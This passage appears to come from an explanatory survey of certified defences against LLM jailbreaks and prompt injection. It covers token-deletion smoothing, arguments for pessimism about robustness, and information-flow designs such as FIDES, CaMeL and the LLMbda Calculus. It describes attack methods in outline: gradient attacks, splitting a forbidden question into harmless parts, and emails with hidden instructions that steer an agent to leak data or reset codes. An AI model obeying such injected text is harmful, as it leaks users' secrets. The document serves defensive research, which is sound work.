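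Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, avoid the assumption by deleting text instead of altering it. In the basic form of this idea, the model votes on many copies of the prompt, each keeping only a random selection of its tokens. If every copy keeps 10 of 100 tokens and an attacker has changed five, about 58% of the copies contain none of the changed ones. The attack can therefore affect at most 42% of the votes, so a refusal that had more than 92% before the attack keeps its majority, whichever five tokens the attacker changes and whatever replaces them.

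A model has difficulty making sense of a prompt with most of its words missing. Cheng and colleagues address this by keeping the structural parts of the prompt intact and training the model on incomplete text. On Llama 3, their method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and retained 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless prompts. The 1.2% was measured against particular attacks and is not a certified rate. A reworded request can also change far more tokens than such a certificate covers.

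*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents another smoothing defence. It needs no access to a model's weights, and the paper reports that it also works against adaptive attacks.

### The case for pessimism

Rando and colleagues argue that such difficulties have been typical of adversarial machine learning since the field turned to language models. They warn that another decade of work may bring little real progress, because the problems are now less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate.

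Robustness is hard to define for a language model because "harmful" has no formal meaning and there is no natural limit on what an attacker may do. Some researchers allow the attacker to retrain the model, which would make no sense for an image classifier, since anyone could retrain one to misclassify images.

The problems are harder to solve because researchers cannot search systematically for the worst case. Gradients help little on discrete text, and people still find better attacks by hand than algorithms do. For images, defenders could train and test against a strong automated attack. Rando and colleagues see "little hope" of principled defences without a formal goal and a bounded attacker. They say nobody can formally analyse the security of several approaches, including random preprocessing, for which they cite SmoothLLM as an example.

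Evaluations depend on judges that can make mistakes. Robey and colleagues encountered this problem when heavily altered prompts led a model to reply that the question made no sense, which several judges are known to count as a jailbreak. A defence that used the evaluator's own judge to block answers would be guaranteed a perfect score. Companies also change their models without notice, so other researchers often cannot repeat a test.

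Rando and colleagues argue that it is hard even to define what a language model must never write, because an attacker can split a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts. They are answering the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, since an image classifier must still recognize cats, while a chatbot can simply never explain how to build a bomb.

### Certifying the system around the model

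The best reply to this argument is that narrow, checkable properties can still be certified. Rando and colleagues themselves recommend working on formal, well-defined sub-problems. They note that a prompt injection often has a clear goal, such as making an agent send an email. Software can check whether the agent sent an email, and to whom, without judging its content.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) sets out the principle behind most of this work. It considers reliable guarantees unlikely for general-purpose agents built on current language models, and proposes restricting an agent once it has read untrusted text so that the text cannot trigger any harmful action. The proof then assumes that the model may obey the attacker, and the perturbation set can include anything the attacker might write.

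Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built such a system at Microsoft, called FIDES. It labels all data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived from several sources inherits their combined restrictions. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails to go to a colleague:

1. The agent fetches the emails, but FIDES stores them under a name and shows the main model only that name.
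2. A separate model without access to any tools writes the summary, which FIDES also stores under a name.
3. The main model orders the system to send the named summary to the colleague.

An instruction hidden in an email can distort the summary but cannot change the recipient, because the model that chooses the recipient never reads the email. Costa and colleagues proved that FIDES can prevent secret data from flowing directly to people who aren't authorized to see it. An observer might still infer a secret indirectly, for instance from the order of the agent's actions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection.

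CaMeL, a similar design from Google DeepMind, has one model write a plan as a program before any model reads untrusted text, but it can miss indirect flows of information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that sets a marker to "rich", changes it if the user's bank balance is low, and sends an email if the marker is still "rich". When the balance is high, the change never runs, so CaMeL does not label the marker as secret, and the email reveals that the balance is high.

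Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents that closes such gaps. They proved that, for every program in the language, changing the secret data cannot change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. A computer checked the proof, which also covers programs that write and run new code. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, two of 1,296 attacks on their agent succeeded, so the theorem does not rule out everything the benchmark counts as a successful attack.

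Other proofs concern the order of actions. For example, an organization might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from its network. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates CaMeL's plan into a finite model and checks every path through it before the agent acts. The model allows any number of passes through a loop, including numbers that could never occur, so the check, like the convex relaxation, can reject something safe. When a check fails, the planner receives the path that broke the rule and tries to repair the plan.

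Useful agents have to disclose some information, which makes a leak harder to define. Dongol compares an agent with an imaginary one that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys injected instructions. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn no more from it than from the imaginary one. For example, if an assistant already sends its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker learns nothing more by injecting an order to send it. An injected order to include a password-reset code would give the attacker new information if the assistant obeyed.

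Dongol proved that an agent meets this standard if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool an injection could use. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single action, that secrets do not affect when the model obeys an injection, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their exact timing. Blocking the tools any later can leave time for a leak. However, an agent that loses its email tool cannot reply to the message it has just read. An agent that can do nothing would also meet the standard, so usefulness has to be tested separately.

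Dongol's framework does not cover injections that make an agent do damage without leaking data. It also does not cover agents whose model chooses each action as it goes, because they have no fixed plan to compare against. Proofs about data flows and tools rely on properties that software can check, such as where an email is going. They offer little protection when the harm lies in a chatbot's answer to its own user, because deciding whether an answer is dangerous still takes a judge that can make mistakes.
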